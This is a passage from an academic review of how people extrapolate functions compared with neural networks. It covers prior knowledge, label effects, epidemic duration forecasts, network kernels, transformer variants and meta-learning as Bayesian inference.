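Busemeyer and colleagues list seven studies, from 1971 to 1995, in which the names of the variables affected how well people learned a function. In their example, people learn how the quality of merchandise depends on its price. These names lead people to expect quality to rise with price, which makes a rising line easier to learn and a falling one harder. People given misleading names do worst, although they gradually learn the correct relationship.

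Byun's 1995 dissertation, *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, had people learn functions that matched their prior knowledge to different degrees. How much this match mattered during training depended on the shape of the function. When Byun repeated the experiment with an extrapolation test, people tended to fall back on their prior knowledge outside the training range, even after they had learned the training function very well.

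A Gaussian process can show how someone might do both. If the learner expects the output *p*(*z*) at an input *z* before seeing any examples, the prediction becomes

m(*z*) = *p*(*z*) + **k**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(**t** − **p**)

where **p** holds the expected outputs at the training inputs. The examples now correct the expectation instead of replacing it. Suppose price and quality both run from 0 to 1, and two people see exact examples from the falling line 1 − *x* at prices of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. One expected quality to equal price, and the other expected the falling line. Both have a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.2.

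| Price | Expected a rising line | Expected a falling line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.00 |

Both people reproduce the examples perfectly. Above 0.7, the first person's predictions start rising again, because the examples are less informative about prices further away.

The model with four types of function, from Lucas and colleagues, would instead keep predicting a falling line, because enough examples of one make a rising line improbable everywhere. Byun's result looks more like the first person in the table. ALM, the associative network, also returns to a rising line outside the training range if its starting weights produce one. Still, Byun judged that no major model of the time adequately explained the effect, and thought the most promising candidate was an extension of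 a 1992 model in which rules compete.

In the last of Byun's experiments, people's hypotheses changed abruptly from one trial to the next. Byun reported this long before Anderson and Seow reported sudden drops in error. Hypothesis testing also seems to explain why the order of the examples matters. According to Busemeyer and colleagues, Byun and DeLosh each compared a random order with one in which the inputs steadily increased. The increasing order helped people learn quadratic and periodic functions but made no difference for rising lines. We would expect this if people try a rising line first and need help only when that guess fails.

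Changing the label on a graph does not always change how people extrapolate it. In *Popular Consensus*, 200 people extrapolated a graph of global climate data labelled either correctly as temperature or falsely as share prices. People judged the trend to be increasing under both labels, whatever they believed about human-caused warming. This test is coarse, because two groups can agree on a trend's direction but disagree about its steepness. DeLosh and colleagues had also found that people extrapolated the arch almost the same way when the story changed from arousal to plant height, but neither story gave people much reason to expect a particular shape.

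### Predictions about everyday quantities

A familiar label can bring to mind a distribution of values. In 2006, Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to predict everyday quantities from a single number, such as the lifespan of a man who is now 90 or the total takings of a film that has made $10 million so far. *Prediction From Minimal Experience* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes people's predictions in this research as agreeing strikingly well with real-world statistics, at least at the group level.

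The proposed explanation is that people start from a prior over totals of that kind. If the quantity has already reached *t*, they rule out every total *T* below *t* and rescale the rest:

P(*T* | *T* ≥ *t*) = P(*T*) / P(*T* ≥ *t*)

They then predict the median of what remains. As a simple example, suppose lifespans follow a normal distribution with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 15, and the share of films earning more than *T* is proportional to 1/*T*.

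| Reached so far | Predicted lifespan (years) | Predicted film total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75 | 20 |
| 60 | 78 | 120 |
| 90 | 96 | 180 |

The same number can lead to different predictions solely because of its label. A man of 90 probably has a few years left, but a film that has made $90 million could easily make another $90 million.

This calculation uses only how far the quantity has got, although in an epidemic new information arrives every day. *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (2025) reports provisional findings that the calculation is an incomplete account of how people predict durations, partly because it cannot take in new information during an event.

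### An epidemic with no familiar precedent

During the first wave of COVID-19 in China, Lu and colleagues asked 418 adults to predict how many days it would take daily new cases to reach zero. Each person answered once a day for two weeks, and the surveys ran from February 6 to March 16, 2020. The researchers supplied no case numbers, so participants had to rely on the news.

On each day, the average prediction of how long the epidemic would last was between 24 and 42 more days, which was too long by a mean of 12.5 days. If people had kept expecting the same end date, their predictions would have shortened by one day each day. The averages shrank more slowly than that, so the expected end date kept moving later. Cases were mostly falling by then, so exponential-growth bias does not explain the error.

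Lu and colleagues compared four explanations of these predictions:

- People combine the number of days so far with a prior over the lengths of epidemics, as they seem to do with lifespans.
- They simulate how infection, recovery and quarantine change the number of cases.
- They fit a bell-shaped curve to the daily cases. The model for this is a GP with a quadratic kernel, applied to the logarithm of the cases.
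- They assume only that nearby days have similar numbers of cases. This model is a GP with a squared-exponential kernel, also on the logarithm.

The last model fitted best, even after a penalty for its number of parameters. People predicted a longer epidemic when the previous day's count was higher, but the first model's predictions could not change with the news. The simulation's predicted end date soon stopped changing, unlike people's. The bell-shaped curve predicted too short an epidemic in late February, when cases stayed roughly level for eleven days, because it must keep falling after its peak.

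So people did not seem to use a prior over epidemic lengths here, probably because few of them had lived through enough epidemics to have one. But the winning model has a built-in assumption about how epidemics end. Its prior mean is zero on the logarithmic scale, so its predicted cases die away beyond the data. The survey question also presupposed that the epidemic would end. The researchers tested only one rule, and they acknowledge that their result does not exclude others.

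They also fitted the models to the daily averages, which hide considerable differences between participants. Over two weeks, about two-thirds of the participants shortened their predictions and the rest lengthened them. People with more depression, anxiety and stress shortened theirs more slowly, but the researchers chose this measure after looking at many others.

To test whether the results depended on the subject of disease, Lu and colleagues told 63 new participants about an unknown object that would eventually stop moving. Thirty-four of them saw the real case numbers, now described as the distance the object had traveled each day. The other 29 saw a series that began the same way but stayed high for longer. The similarity model again fitted best, with one set of parameters for both groups. This suggests that people generalized in a similar way under both stories. It does not show that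 the story had no effect on their predictions, because these participants saw the numbers on the screen, whereas the survey participants had to find them in the news.

In a second control experiment, 86 people first saw a histogram of how long 100 similar objects had traveled before stopping. The average was 43 days for some participants and 93 for others. On the first day, people who had seen the longer durations predicted that the object would keep moving for longer. Over the following days, predictions tended to converge among people who saw the same series but different histograms, and moved apart among people who saw the same histogram but different series.

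The prior therefore mattered most at the start. In Byun's experiment it kept its influence, probably because people who extrapolated received no feedback outside the training range. People may also expect more structure in familiar subjects than in unfamiliar ones. Lu and colleagues cite forecasting research by Quiroga and others, in which people used kernels suited to different everyday situations and a mixture of rules and similarity explained their forecasts well.

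### Learning which functions to expect

Labels draw on what people learned before the experiment. Li and colleagues gave people the relevant experience during the experiment, so the researchers knew exactly what each person had seen. Each participant worked through 4 practice graphs, 10 training graphs and then 4 or 5 test graphs. Each graph showed some exact points from a function and a vertical line, and the participant clicked where they thought the function would cross the line. They saw the correct answer after each training graph but not after the test graphs.

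The two groups in each experiment had different training functions and the same test graphs.

| Experiment | Participants | First group's functions | Second group's functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | Mean of 95 | Mean of 45 |
| 2 | 105 | Rising trend | Falling trend |
| 3 | 100 | Length scale of 2 | Length scale of 11 |

Li and colleagues explained the effect of training with a hierarchical Bayesian model. From earlier functions, it learns which values to expect for a Gaussian process's settings, such as its mean, slope or length scale. Its calculation has four steps:

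1. Begin with several candidate distributions for a setting θ. Each candidate *c* is a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation, and all are equally probable.
2. After *N* training functions with outputs **t**₁ to **t**_N, update the probability of each candidate:

   P(*c* | functions) ∝ P(*c*) ∫ P(**t**₁ | θ) × … × P(**t**_N | θ) × P(θ | *c*) dθ

3. Mix the candidates in proportion to their new probabilities. The result is a learned prior over θ.
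4. For a new function, draw many values of θ from this prior, work out the GP prediction for each one, and average the predictions.

The second step multiplies the evidence from separate functions. If every training function made one value of θ three times as probable as another, ten functions would favor it by about 59,000 to 1. A learner who calculated this way would change their expectations quickly. A second version of the model also uses the visible points on the test graph to update θ before the fourth step.

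On all five test graphs, people who had trained on functions with a higher mean gave higher average predictions. The estimated difference was 7.2 units, compared with a difference of 50 between the means of the training functions. The version of the model that also learned from the test graph came closer to people's answers but still predicted too large a difference.

The gap could be smaller if people assume a longer length scale. On a graph with a single visible point, a learner who expects a mean of *p* predicts *p* + *w*(*t* − *p*), where *t* is the visible output and *w* is its correlation with the output at the new input. If two people's means differ by 50, their predictions differ by 50(1 − *w*). With the true length scale of 2, a point two units away has a *w* of 0.61, which gives a gap of about 20. A gap of 7.2 would require a *w* of 0.86, and so a length scale of about 3.6. Li and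 colleagues similarly suggest that some participants occasionally answered as if the functions were smoother than they were.

Another, simpler reason may be that everyone had practiced on two high functions and two low ones, so both groups had some experience with the other kind, while the model learned only from the ten training functions. One setting of a heuristic that gave most weight to the most recent points also predicted people's answers better than the GP did.

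The test graphs in the second experiment showed only one point, which gives no information about the slope. People trained on rising functions still predicted lower values than the other group to the left of the point and higher values to the right. If the researchers used the usual 0 and 1 coding in their regression, the groups differed by about 22 units on one side and 17 on the other.

A kernel alone cannot represent this preference. A zero-mean GP gives every function the same probability as its mirror image, so a rising line is as likely as a falling one. When Li and colleagues combined a linear and a squared-exponential kernel and made the prediction pass through the visible point, they got a flat line for both groups. To reproduce the difference, they needed a sloping prior mean and a learned distribution over its slope.

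Even so, the flat line had the lower mean squared error, because people's average answers stayed fairly close to the visible point and the model with learned slopes exaggerated the difference between the groups. For example, if one group answers 10 units above the point and the other 10 units below, a model that predicts 30 above and 30 below is off by 20 each time. A flat line is off by only 10, although it predicts no difference between the groups, which is the effect the experiment was designed to find.

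Li and colleagues point out that people also had to decide whether their earlier experience was relevant. The training graphs had shown several points, so a graph with a single point may have looked like a different kind of problem. The model applies what it has learned without making that decision.

People who had trained on rougher functions moved back towards the mean when they extrapolated, while those who had trained on smoother functions continued from the visible points. These patterns match predictions made with different length scales. For example, if a visible output is 90 and the mean is 60, the prediction four units away is 64 with a length scale of 2 (rougher) and 88 with a length scale of 11 (smoother).

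Models that learned the length scale matched people's answers much better than a model that used the true values. They also matched better than several simple heuristics, including always predicting the average of the training functions. Learning from the test graph did not improve the match this time, perhaps because people notice a change in smoothness less easily than a change in height.

On some of these test graphs, the answers within one group formed two clusters, one near the mean and one along a smooth continuation. Unlike a GP with one fixed length scale, the hierarchical model can produce both clusters because it uses several length scales. Some participants seem to have switched between the two strategies from graph to graph.

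The three experiments are good evidence that recent experience changes people's predictions, but they have limits as a study of extrapolation. Some test questions were about gaps between visible points instead of inputs beyond them. People made only one prediction per graph, so their answers do not show what shape they had in mind. All the points stayed in view, and Li and colleagues leave open whether people would learn the same expectations from examples shown one at a time.

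### What counts as the human answer

These results suggest that there is no single way people extrapolate a given set of points. The two groups in the second experiment had opposite preferences, which pooling their data would have mostly hidden.

Earlier functions can also matter in a study with only one group, as they seemed to for Wilson and colleagues' participants. A network that receives only the last set of points has less information than those people had. For a fair comparison, the researcher has to give the network the earlier functions too, or use only people's first answers.

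Researchers comparing people with neural networks also need to choose variable labels carefully. They can tell a language model that a variable is a lifespan or a film's takings, but a network that takes only numbers cannot use that information. Neutral labels make the comparison fairer, but people still tend to start by expecting a rising line.

People also differ on the same task. In *Function estimation*, university students drew the function they saw in a scatter plot. Some drew smooth curves, like polynomials, that followed the overall pattern, while others tracked the individual points more closely. A network is therefore best compared with the whole spread of answers from people who had the same instructions, labels and earlier examples.

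A variable's label can matter more than any of these averages in determining which generalization is intended. If someone enters 90 in a column headed "age" and asks for the final value, the label rules out 180 because people don't live that long.

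## Neural networks set beside people (2021 to 2025)

An ordinary neural network's predictions outside its training range depend mostly on its design, and researchers understood much of that dependence by 2020. Comparisons with people came later, and few gave people and networks the same problems.

### What ordinary networks predict outside their range

A feedforward network passes its input through one or more layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed activation function φ to the total. With one input and one layer of *H* units, the network computes

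f(*x*) = *v*₁φ(*w*₁*x* + *b*₁) + … + *v*_H φ(*w*_H *x* + *b*_H)

and training adjusts the numbers *v*, *w* and *b*. Each rectified linear unit (ReLU) adds one corner to the curve, where it switches between zero and a sloping line. Beyond the outermost corners, the output is a straight line. A saturating unit such as tanh levels off at −1 or 1 instead, so a network of these units eventually goes flat.

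Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved both results for any fixed number of layers, so neither kind of network can continue a wave forever. In their experiments, networks with 512 units learned a line, an S-shaped curve, a sine wave or a quadratic from inputs between −5 and 5. Outside that range, the activation function determined whether the outputs headed towards infinity, as in ReLU networks, or leveled off, as in tanh networks.

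The proofs concern inputs very far from the examples, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that ReLU networks' predictions become almost linear as soon as inputs leave the training range. Lines fitted to these predictions always had an *R*² above 0.99. The networks therefore extrapolated linear functions well but failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots.

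Later work has mostly refined these findings. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) reports much larger errors on quadratics and cubics than on lines, and finds that letting the network select among several activation functions reduces them. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) examines GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. A single GELU unit is nearly straight on one side and nearly zero on the other, but whole networks diverge on both sides.

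Repetition can also be built into the network's activation function. Ziyin and colleagues proposed one called Snake, *x* + sin²(*ax*)/*a*, which adds a regular ripple to a straight line. A Snake network that learned a sine wave continued it at the right frequency but not quite the right height. Ziyin and colleagues also proved that a large enough Snake network can match any well-behaved periodic function, though the proof doesn't show that training will find the weights needed.

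Another approach is to have the network predict the next value from the last few values, rather than from the input's position, then treat its prediction as the latest value and repeat. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) found that recurrent networks extrapolated reasonably well this way, unless recent values were a poor guide to the next ones. The tenth cycle of a wave contains the same values as the first, so the network's inputs stay within the range it was trained on even when the wave continues past the training data. A rising line's values keep growing, so they eventually leave that range.

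### The arch and the wave

If a ReLU network closely fits the arch from the 1997 experiment up to a dose of 70 and has no corners beyond that, it follows the straight continuation from the edge, which was within about one unit of the students' average at a dose of 99. The match depends heavily on where the last corner is. If that corner is at 60 and the network is exact at 60 and 70, it predicts 104 at a dose of 99 instead of 80.

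This agreement is a coincidence in that the two straight lines have different causes. The network's line comes from its units, and the network would extend any other pattern with a straight line too. The students' answers fell below the straight line at low doses, and some students followed the arch almost exactly. A tanh network is more like the few students who repeated outputs they had already learned, or like ALM, the associative network in that experiment.

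Even when the function is a straight line, a network's extrapolation can depend on how the researcher codes the inputs. Xu and colleagues proved that a very wide ReLU network will recover a line through zero, given enough examples, if the examples lie on both sides of zero. With several inputs, the examples must lie in every direction from zero. Doses from 30 to 70 are all on one side, so the guarantee does not cover them. Subtracting the midpoint from the doses and outputs before training would meet the condition, but it would make no difference to a student looking at bars.

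Networks and people differ most on periodic patterns in graphs, which people readily continue. The wave from the first section oscillates between 9 and 21 every four units. At input 10 it passes 15, rising at 9.4 per unit. A ReLU network that fitted the wave closely up to that point and then continued in a straight line would predict about 53 at input 14, where the wave is back at 15. If the training data ended one unit later, at a peak, the same network would predict 21 from then on. Someone who had noticed the repeating pattern would continue it in nearly the same way in both cases.

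### A wide network's kernel

Radford Neal's result about networks with infinitely many units makes it possible to describe these biases in the same terms as people's. Before training, the network's weights are random. Its output is then a sum of many small independent contributions, so as the number of units grows, the network becomes a Gaussian process. If the variance of each *v* is 1/*H*, its kernel is

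k(*x*, *x*′) = E[φ(*wx* + *b*) φ(*wx*′ + *b*)]

where E averages over the random values of *w* and *b*. Li and colleagues, who fitted kernels to networks' predictions, note that others have since extended the correspondence to deep networks and more modern designs.

For ReLU units, with *w* and *b* drawn from standard normal distributions, the average is

k(*x*, *x*′) = *rr*′[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / 2π

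Here *r* = √(1 + *x*²), *r*′ = √(1 + *x*′²), and θ is the angle between the directions (1, *x*) and (1, *x*′). As *x*′ grows, the angle approaches a constant and *r*′ grows in proportion to *x*′, so the kernel value for each stored example approaches a straight line. The prediction is a weighted sum of these values, so it also approaches a straight line. With saturating units, the kernel values approach constants, and so does the prediction.

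The table applies these kernels to the two exact examples from the section on Gaussian processes, (1, 1) and (2, 2). The saturating unit is the error function, which has nearly the same shape as tanh.

| Kernel | Input 1.5 | Input 4 | Input 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.50 | 4.00 | 40.0 |
| Wide network, ReLU units | 1.50 | 3.97 | 39.0 |
| Wide network, saturating units | 1.60 | 2.48 | 2.5 |
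| Squared-exponential, length scale 1 | 1.65 | 0.29 | 0.0 |

In these terms, a wide ReLU network is biased toward straight lines, as people are, but not toward rising ones, because its prior has a mean of zero. Neither network kernel has a periodic part like the one in Schulz and colleagues' grammar.

The table shows what Bayes' rule implies for a network with random weights. Training by gradient descent leads to a different kernel, the neural tangent kernel, which Xu and colleagues used in their proofs. This kernel describes training exactly only if the network is infinitely wide and its weights change in infinitely small steps. In an ordinary network, the hidden units also change during training, so a kernel computed before training can miss some of what the network learns.

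### Training on the curves people find easy

In *A Self-Supervised Framework for Function Learning and Extrapolation*, Segert and Cohen (2021) asked how a learner could acquire useful knowledge about curves without being given a kernel. They trained an encoder network to turn each 100-point curve into a code of 128 numbers. Half of the 500,000 training curves came from 13 kernels based on Schulz and colleagues' grammar, and the other half from a spectral mixture kernel.

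The encoder learned by self-supervision, which means that nobody labeled the curves. Segert and Cohen made two distorted copies of each curve by stretching it unevenly, cropping and rescaling it, and sometimes turning it upside down. For each copy *i*, training increased

s(*i*, *i*′) − τ ln Σⱼ exp(s(*i*, *j*)/τ)

where s measures the similarity of two codes, *i*′ is the other copy of the same curve, *j* runs over all the other copies in the batch, and τ is 0.5. The first term rewards similar codes for the two copies, and the second penalizes codes that resemble those of other curves.

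Segert and Cohen then froze the encoder and trained small additional models on its codes. They tested three tasks:

- **Naming the kernel.** With ten labeled examples of each of the 14 kernels, the system identified the right one 55 percent of the time. With 300 examples it reached 76 percent. Guessing would give 7 percent.
- **Choosing a continuation.** Given a compositional and a spectral mixture continuation, it chose the one from the kernel that had generated the curve up to 81 percent of the time. The best of the rival encoders reached 74 percent.
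- **Producing a continuation.** From the first 80 points, it predicted the last 20. Its predictions had a correlation of up to 0.64 with the true curve, compared with 0.58 for the best rival and 0.84 for a Gaussian process that knew the correct kernel.

In the third task, the encoder only estimated the type of curve. A weighted sum of the previous 20 values, fitted for that type, then extrapolated the curve. Without the types, the same kind of weighted sum reached only 0.19. Segert and Cohen connect this to evidence that people's continuations depend on which category they think a curve belongs to.

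They took the curves and two of the tasks from research on people, but tested no people and scored every answer against the true curve. The scoring matters most for the choice task. Schulz and colleagues found that people prefer compositional continuations, and a network with the same preference would get only about a third of the questions about spectral mixture curves right. Training the encoder to treat a curve and its upside-down copy as similar also works against the human preference for rising lines.

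### A transformer that receives only differences

In 2023, Segert and Cohen made two changes to the transformer, a design that uses "attention" to weigh how much each part of its input should influence the others.

First, they gave the network the differences between every pair of values instead of the values themselves. For 9, 15, 21, these differences are 6, 6 and 12, and they would be the same for 1009, 1015, 1021. A line that has risen beyond any value in training therefore still has the same step from one point to the next. The network predicts the difference between the next value and each earlier one. If it predicts differences of 18, 12 and 6, adding them to 9, 15 and 21 gives three estimates of 27. The median of these estimates is the network's answer, and their spread is a measure of its uncertainty.

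Second, they added a learned attention window, based on their earlier model of people, in which each value depends on only a few before it. The window multiplies the attention between two points a distance *d* apart by

F(*d*) = [1 − σ(*d*/*b* − *a*)] / [1 − σ(−*a*)]

where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)). This factor is 1 at distance zero and falls as the distance grows. Training sets *a* and *b*, and so determines how far back the network looks.

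Segert and Cohen trained each model on 320,000 noisy curves of 20 points, each equally likely to be a line, a sine wave or a smooth random curve. They then tested how well it predicted the next ten points of 2,500 new curves, with each prediction added to the input before the model made the next. The table gives the mean squared error against the true curve, averaged over three trained copies of each model.

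| Model | Lines | Waves | Smooth curves | Reported overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.109 | 0.213 | 1.501 | 0.545 |
| With learned window | 0.368 | 0.056 | 0.810 | 0.415 |
| With differences only | 0.073 | 0.163 | 1.109 | 0.401 |
| With both | 0.069 | 0.085 | 1.063 | 0.365 |

Using differences reduced the error on all three types of curve. The window helped greatly with waves and smooth curves, but used alone it more than tripled the error on lines. The overall scores may overstate the advantage of combining the two changes. Segert and Cohen say that the test curves were evenly split among the types, but a plain average of the three columns gives 0.406 for the combined model and 0.411 for the window alone.

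The results for smooth curves are also weak in absolute terms. These curves had a mean of zero and a variance of 1, so a model that always predicted zero would have an error of about 1. Only the transformer with the window alone had a lower error. Segert and Cohen calculated that an ideal learner's predictions would have an average standard deviation of 0.80, which implies an error of at least 0.64.

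This study tested no people either. It relates to human behavior through the finding that people extrapolate lines more accurately than oscillations. The standard transformer also extrapolated lines more accurately, but the model with only the window did better on oscillations. In the combined model, the difference in accuracy between lines and oscillations was smaller than the variation between trained copies. The two changes made the transformer more accurate, but there is little evidence that they made it more like people.

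### Combining what was learned separately

*Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization* (Dekker, Otto and Summerfield, 2022) tested both people and networks. Participants learned to drag a pirate to a hidden location in a circular arena, guided by a colored shape. In one version, color determined the horizontal position and shape the vertical, or the other way around. In another, one feature determined the distance from the center and the other the angle. Five colors and five shapes made 25 combinations. In each of 14 blocks, people learned nine of them with feedback, then answered the other 16 without it.

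The networks received the same combinations on the same schedule. Dekker and colleagues compared how probable each learner's test answers were under two models. One model placed a narrow bell curve around the correct location, and the other treated every location as equally likely. They called a learner a generalizer if the first model better explained its test answers in the second half of the experiment. By this measure, 72 percent of people generalized, compared with 11 percent of standard networks.

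The gap depended on which combinations the learners practiced. When the nine examples formed one row and one column of the grid, about three-quarters of people generalized but none of the 63 networks did. When the examples lay along the diagonals, 21 of 61 people and 24 of 61 networks generalized. The human figures exclude 127 of the 605 participants, most of them for failing to learn the training examples well enough.

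The networks could move the pirate horizontally or vertically, outwards from the center, or around it. They failed because several mixtures of these movements reached all nine training locations, but only one would also reach the other 16. Practice helped people find the right mixture when it varied one feature at a time. In a second experiment with the grid, 47 of 58 people generalized after learning the row and the column separately, compared with 36 of 60 who saw the same examples in random order. Learning them separately did not help standard networks.

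Dekker and colleagues then modified the network so that a connection between a feature and a movement opened only if the two tended to change together from one trial to the next. With this change, 69 percent of networks generalized, and separating the features helped them too. In one condition, however, only 8 of 56 modified networks generalized, compared with 39 of 56 people. They designed the change to reproduce the human results, so it shows that this mechanism could produce those results, not that people use it.

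Dekker and colleagues describe this generalization as extrapolation, but the test used new combinations of colors, shapes and coordinates that had all appeared in training. Their experiment is closer to the test of composition that the grammar of kernels still lacked. In *Compositional learning of functions in humans and machines* (2024), people also did well at combining visual functions they had just learned, regardless of the order of the functions.

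### Learning the simple rule first

*From simple to complex* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, compared the order in which people and networks learn. In it, 87 people classified pictures of bees as good or bad. The bees differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs, which gave eight possible bees. A rule based on one feature classified most of them correctly, but not all. Participants saw each bee once in each of 48 blocks.

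The networks had 20 hidden ReLU units and learned the same classifications. They received three numbers, each zero or one, instead of pictures, so they did not have to work out which features of an image mattered. Both people and networks learned the bees that fitted a simple rule before they learned the exceptions.

Rubruck and colleagues also measured each learner's complexity by its sensitivity, the average number of single-feature changes that would change its answer for a bee. Sensitivity is 0 for a learner that calls every bee good, 1 for a learner that uses one feature, and 3 for a learner whose answer changes whenever any feature changes. It rose during training in both people and networks. The researchers could calculate sensitivity directly for networks, but for people they had to infer the rule from a series of choices.

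Afterwards, people classified bees with one feature hidden. Among the 20 people analyzed, those who had relied more on a feature during training also relied on it more in this test. The networks did not take the test, so the study shows that people and networks learned in a similar order, as measured against the correct labels, but not that they generalize in the same way. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) found that people and networks were also similar even earlier in learning, when both tended towards the single response pattern that works best if one ignores the input.

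### Very few comparisons use the same items

No study from 2025 or 2026 described here trained an ordinary network on the same numerical function as a group of people and then compared their extrapolations point by point. DeLosh and colleagues' 1997 test of ALM came closer to this design. Jagadish and colleagues show a network's extrapolations beside the students' answers from the 1997 experiment, which they read off the original plot, but they had trained the network on tasks chosen to give it human-like inductive biases. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) concerns the order of objects instead of continuous functions. Its participants learned the order of seven images from neighboring pairs and were then tested on pairs up to six places apart.

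The most closely matched comparison is a follow-up to the bee experiment. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one network for each of 207 people, using that person's exact sequence of 240 trials. A rule based on one feature correctly classified six of the eight items, and the other two were exceptions. During training, the exceptions became more common for one group, became less common for another, and stayed equally common for a third. The table gives the share of each group that had learned both the rule and the exceptions by the final test.

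| Training order | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions increase | 65% | 51% |
| Constant mix | 44% | 41% |
| Exceptions decrease | 19% | 29% |

Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' learning rate and noise to match people's average accuracy, so some of this agreement is by design. They also found that gradually adding exceptions improved people's accuracy on the items that followed the rule, but slightly reduced the networks' accuracy on them.

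A second experiment kept the same learning rate and noise, which made it a stricter test. Its 1,027 participants first learned either a one-feature rule or a rule that required two features. In both people and networks, gradually introducing exceptions later improved performance on them more if the first rule had used one feature. When the researchers froze the networks' hidden layer, the first rule no longer made a difference. The effect therefore depended on changes in the hidden units, so a fixed kernel could not have produced it. But the final test used only items from training, so the close match between people and networks is not evidence about how either extrapolates.

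One comparison did ask people and networks to extend the same line. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) showed 131 people a short sloping segment at the lower left of a picture and a column of 11 dots on the right, and asked which dot the segment would hit if extended. The correct answer was the top dot, but only six people chose it when counting from the top, and the average answer was between the fourth and fifth dots. Five vision-language models, which answer questions about images, received the same picture and wording and chose the top dot in 2 of 299 trials.

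The researchers scored errors from 0 for the top dot to 10 for the bottom one. People averaged 4.15 and the five models between 4.91 and 7.78. The correct dot was at the top of the column, so errors were possible in only one direction, though Watanabe and colleagues emphasize that people and models all erred in the same direction. Someone who always chose the middle dot would score 5, and three of the models scored between 4.91 and 5.17.

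Internal evidence from one of these models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, suggests it was not simply guessing. The researchers could recover the segment's angle from the part of the model that processes images, with an average error of about 2 degrees. The correct answer, "1", was also the most probable digit in the model's middle layers before later layers shifted towards "5". A picture with the correct dot in the middle of the column would show whether the model makes the same error as people or just prefers middle answers.

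## Networks trained to acquire human-like expectations (2022 to 2025)

An ordinary network's expectations come mostly from its design. Researchers can give a network different expectations by training it on many functions they choose, a method called meta-learning. Jagadish and colleagues used meta-learning to build a network whose expectations reflect everyday relationships, such as how crop yield varies with rainfall, and then compared its predictions with people's.

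### Training on many small problems

In ordinary training, a network adjusts its weights to fit examples from one function. In meta-learning, training covers thousands of functions and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a function at random from a chosen collection.
2. Give the network some input-output pairs from it, followed by a new input.
3. Score the network's prediction for the new input.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to improve the score, and start again with another function.

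The researcher then freezes the weights and gives the network a few examples from an unfamiliar function. The examples change the signals between the network's layers but not its weights, so this is in-context learning.

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual version of this set-up for transformers. The transformers received a sequence of input-output pairs and predicted each output from its input and the pairs before it. After training on random linear functions, the transformers predicted new linear functions about as accurately as least squares.

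### Why the training functions become the prior

Suppose the examples 9, 15, 21 come up many times during training, and the network must predict the next output. In 800 of every 801 cases, the function is a line and the answer is 27. In the remaining case, it is the sine wave from the first section and the answer is 15. The input is always the same, so the network has to give the same prediction every time. If training penalizes a low probability for the correct answer, the best prediction gives 27 a probability of 800/801. A Bayesian learner whose prior favors the line by 800 to 1 would predict the same.

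Müller, Hollmann and colleagues proved the general result in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021). Let *D* be the examples, *x* the new input, *y* its output, and q(*y* | *x*, *D*) the probability the network assigns to *y*.

1. Training minimizes the average of −ln q(*y* | *x*, *D*) over all the functions, examples and new inputs that it can produce.
2. Take all the cases with the same *D* and *x*. Several functions may have produced them. The share of these cases in which the output is *y* is

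   p(*y* | *x*, *D*) = Σ p(*y* | *x*, *f*) P(*f* | *D*)

   where the sum runs over functions *f*, and P(*f* | *D*) is the posterior probability of *f* if the training distribution is the prior.
3. The average penalty for these cases is

   −Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

   where the sums run over possible outputs. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network. The second, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise.
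4. The penalty is therefore lowest when the network's prediction equals the Bayesian one for every set of examples.

A researcher can define this prior with a collection of functions to sample from, without writing a formula, and can change the prior by changing the collection. If training uses squared error instead, the best prediction is the posterior average, which in the example is just under 27.

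Ortega, Wang and colleagues had already described meta-learning in these Bayesian terms in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019). Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues found in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) that meta-trained networks behaved like ideal Bayesian learners on a range of prediction and choice tasks. When Müller and colleagues trained a transformer on functions from a Gaussian process, it gave almost the same averages and confidence intervals as the exact formulas.

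The proof assumes perfect training. It also assumes that the network can represent the ideal solution, which *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) states explicitly. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that transformers approximated the Bayesian prediction less well when the inputs had more dimensions or the training mixture had more components.

The average in the first step also covers only cases that training can produce. If the training functions all cover inputs from 0 to 100, the network can learn to extrapolate from examples between 30 and 70 to an input of 90, because training includes such cases. At an input of 150, the proof no longer applies, and the network returns to its default extrapolation.

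### Ten thousand problems from a language model

Lucas and colleagues had admitted that they could not count the functions people encounter in life. Jagadish and colleagues instead used a language model, Claude 2, to generate examples. They first asked it for the names of related quantities, such as calorie intake and weight. For each pair, they then asked for 20 pairs of values, such as (2,300, 152) and (1,850, 143). This produced about 10,000 problems, many about education, health or farming.

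To find out what kinds of function the problems contained, they fitted four formulas to each one and chose the formula with the lowest value of

BIC = *N* ln(SSE) + *k* ln *N*

where *N* is the number of points, SSE is the sum of squared errors, and *k* is the number of adjustable values in the formula. The second term penalizes complicated formulas. A line has two adjustable values and their exponential has three, so with 20 points the exponential wins only if its squared error is at least 14 percent smaller.

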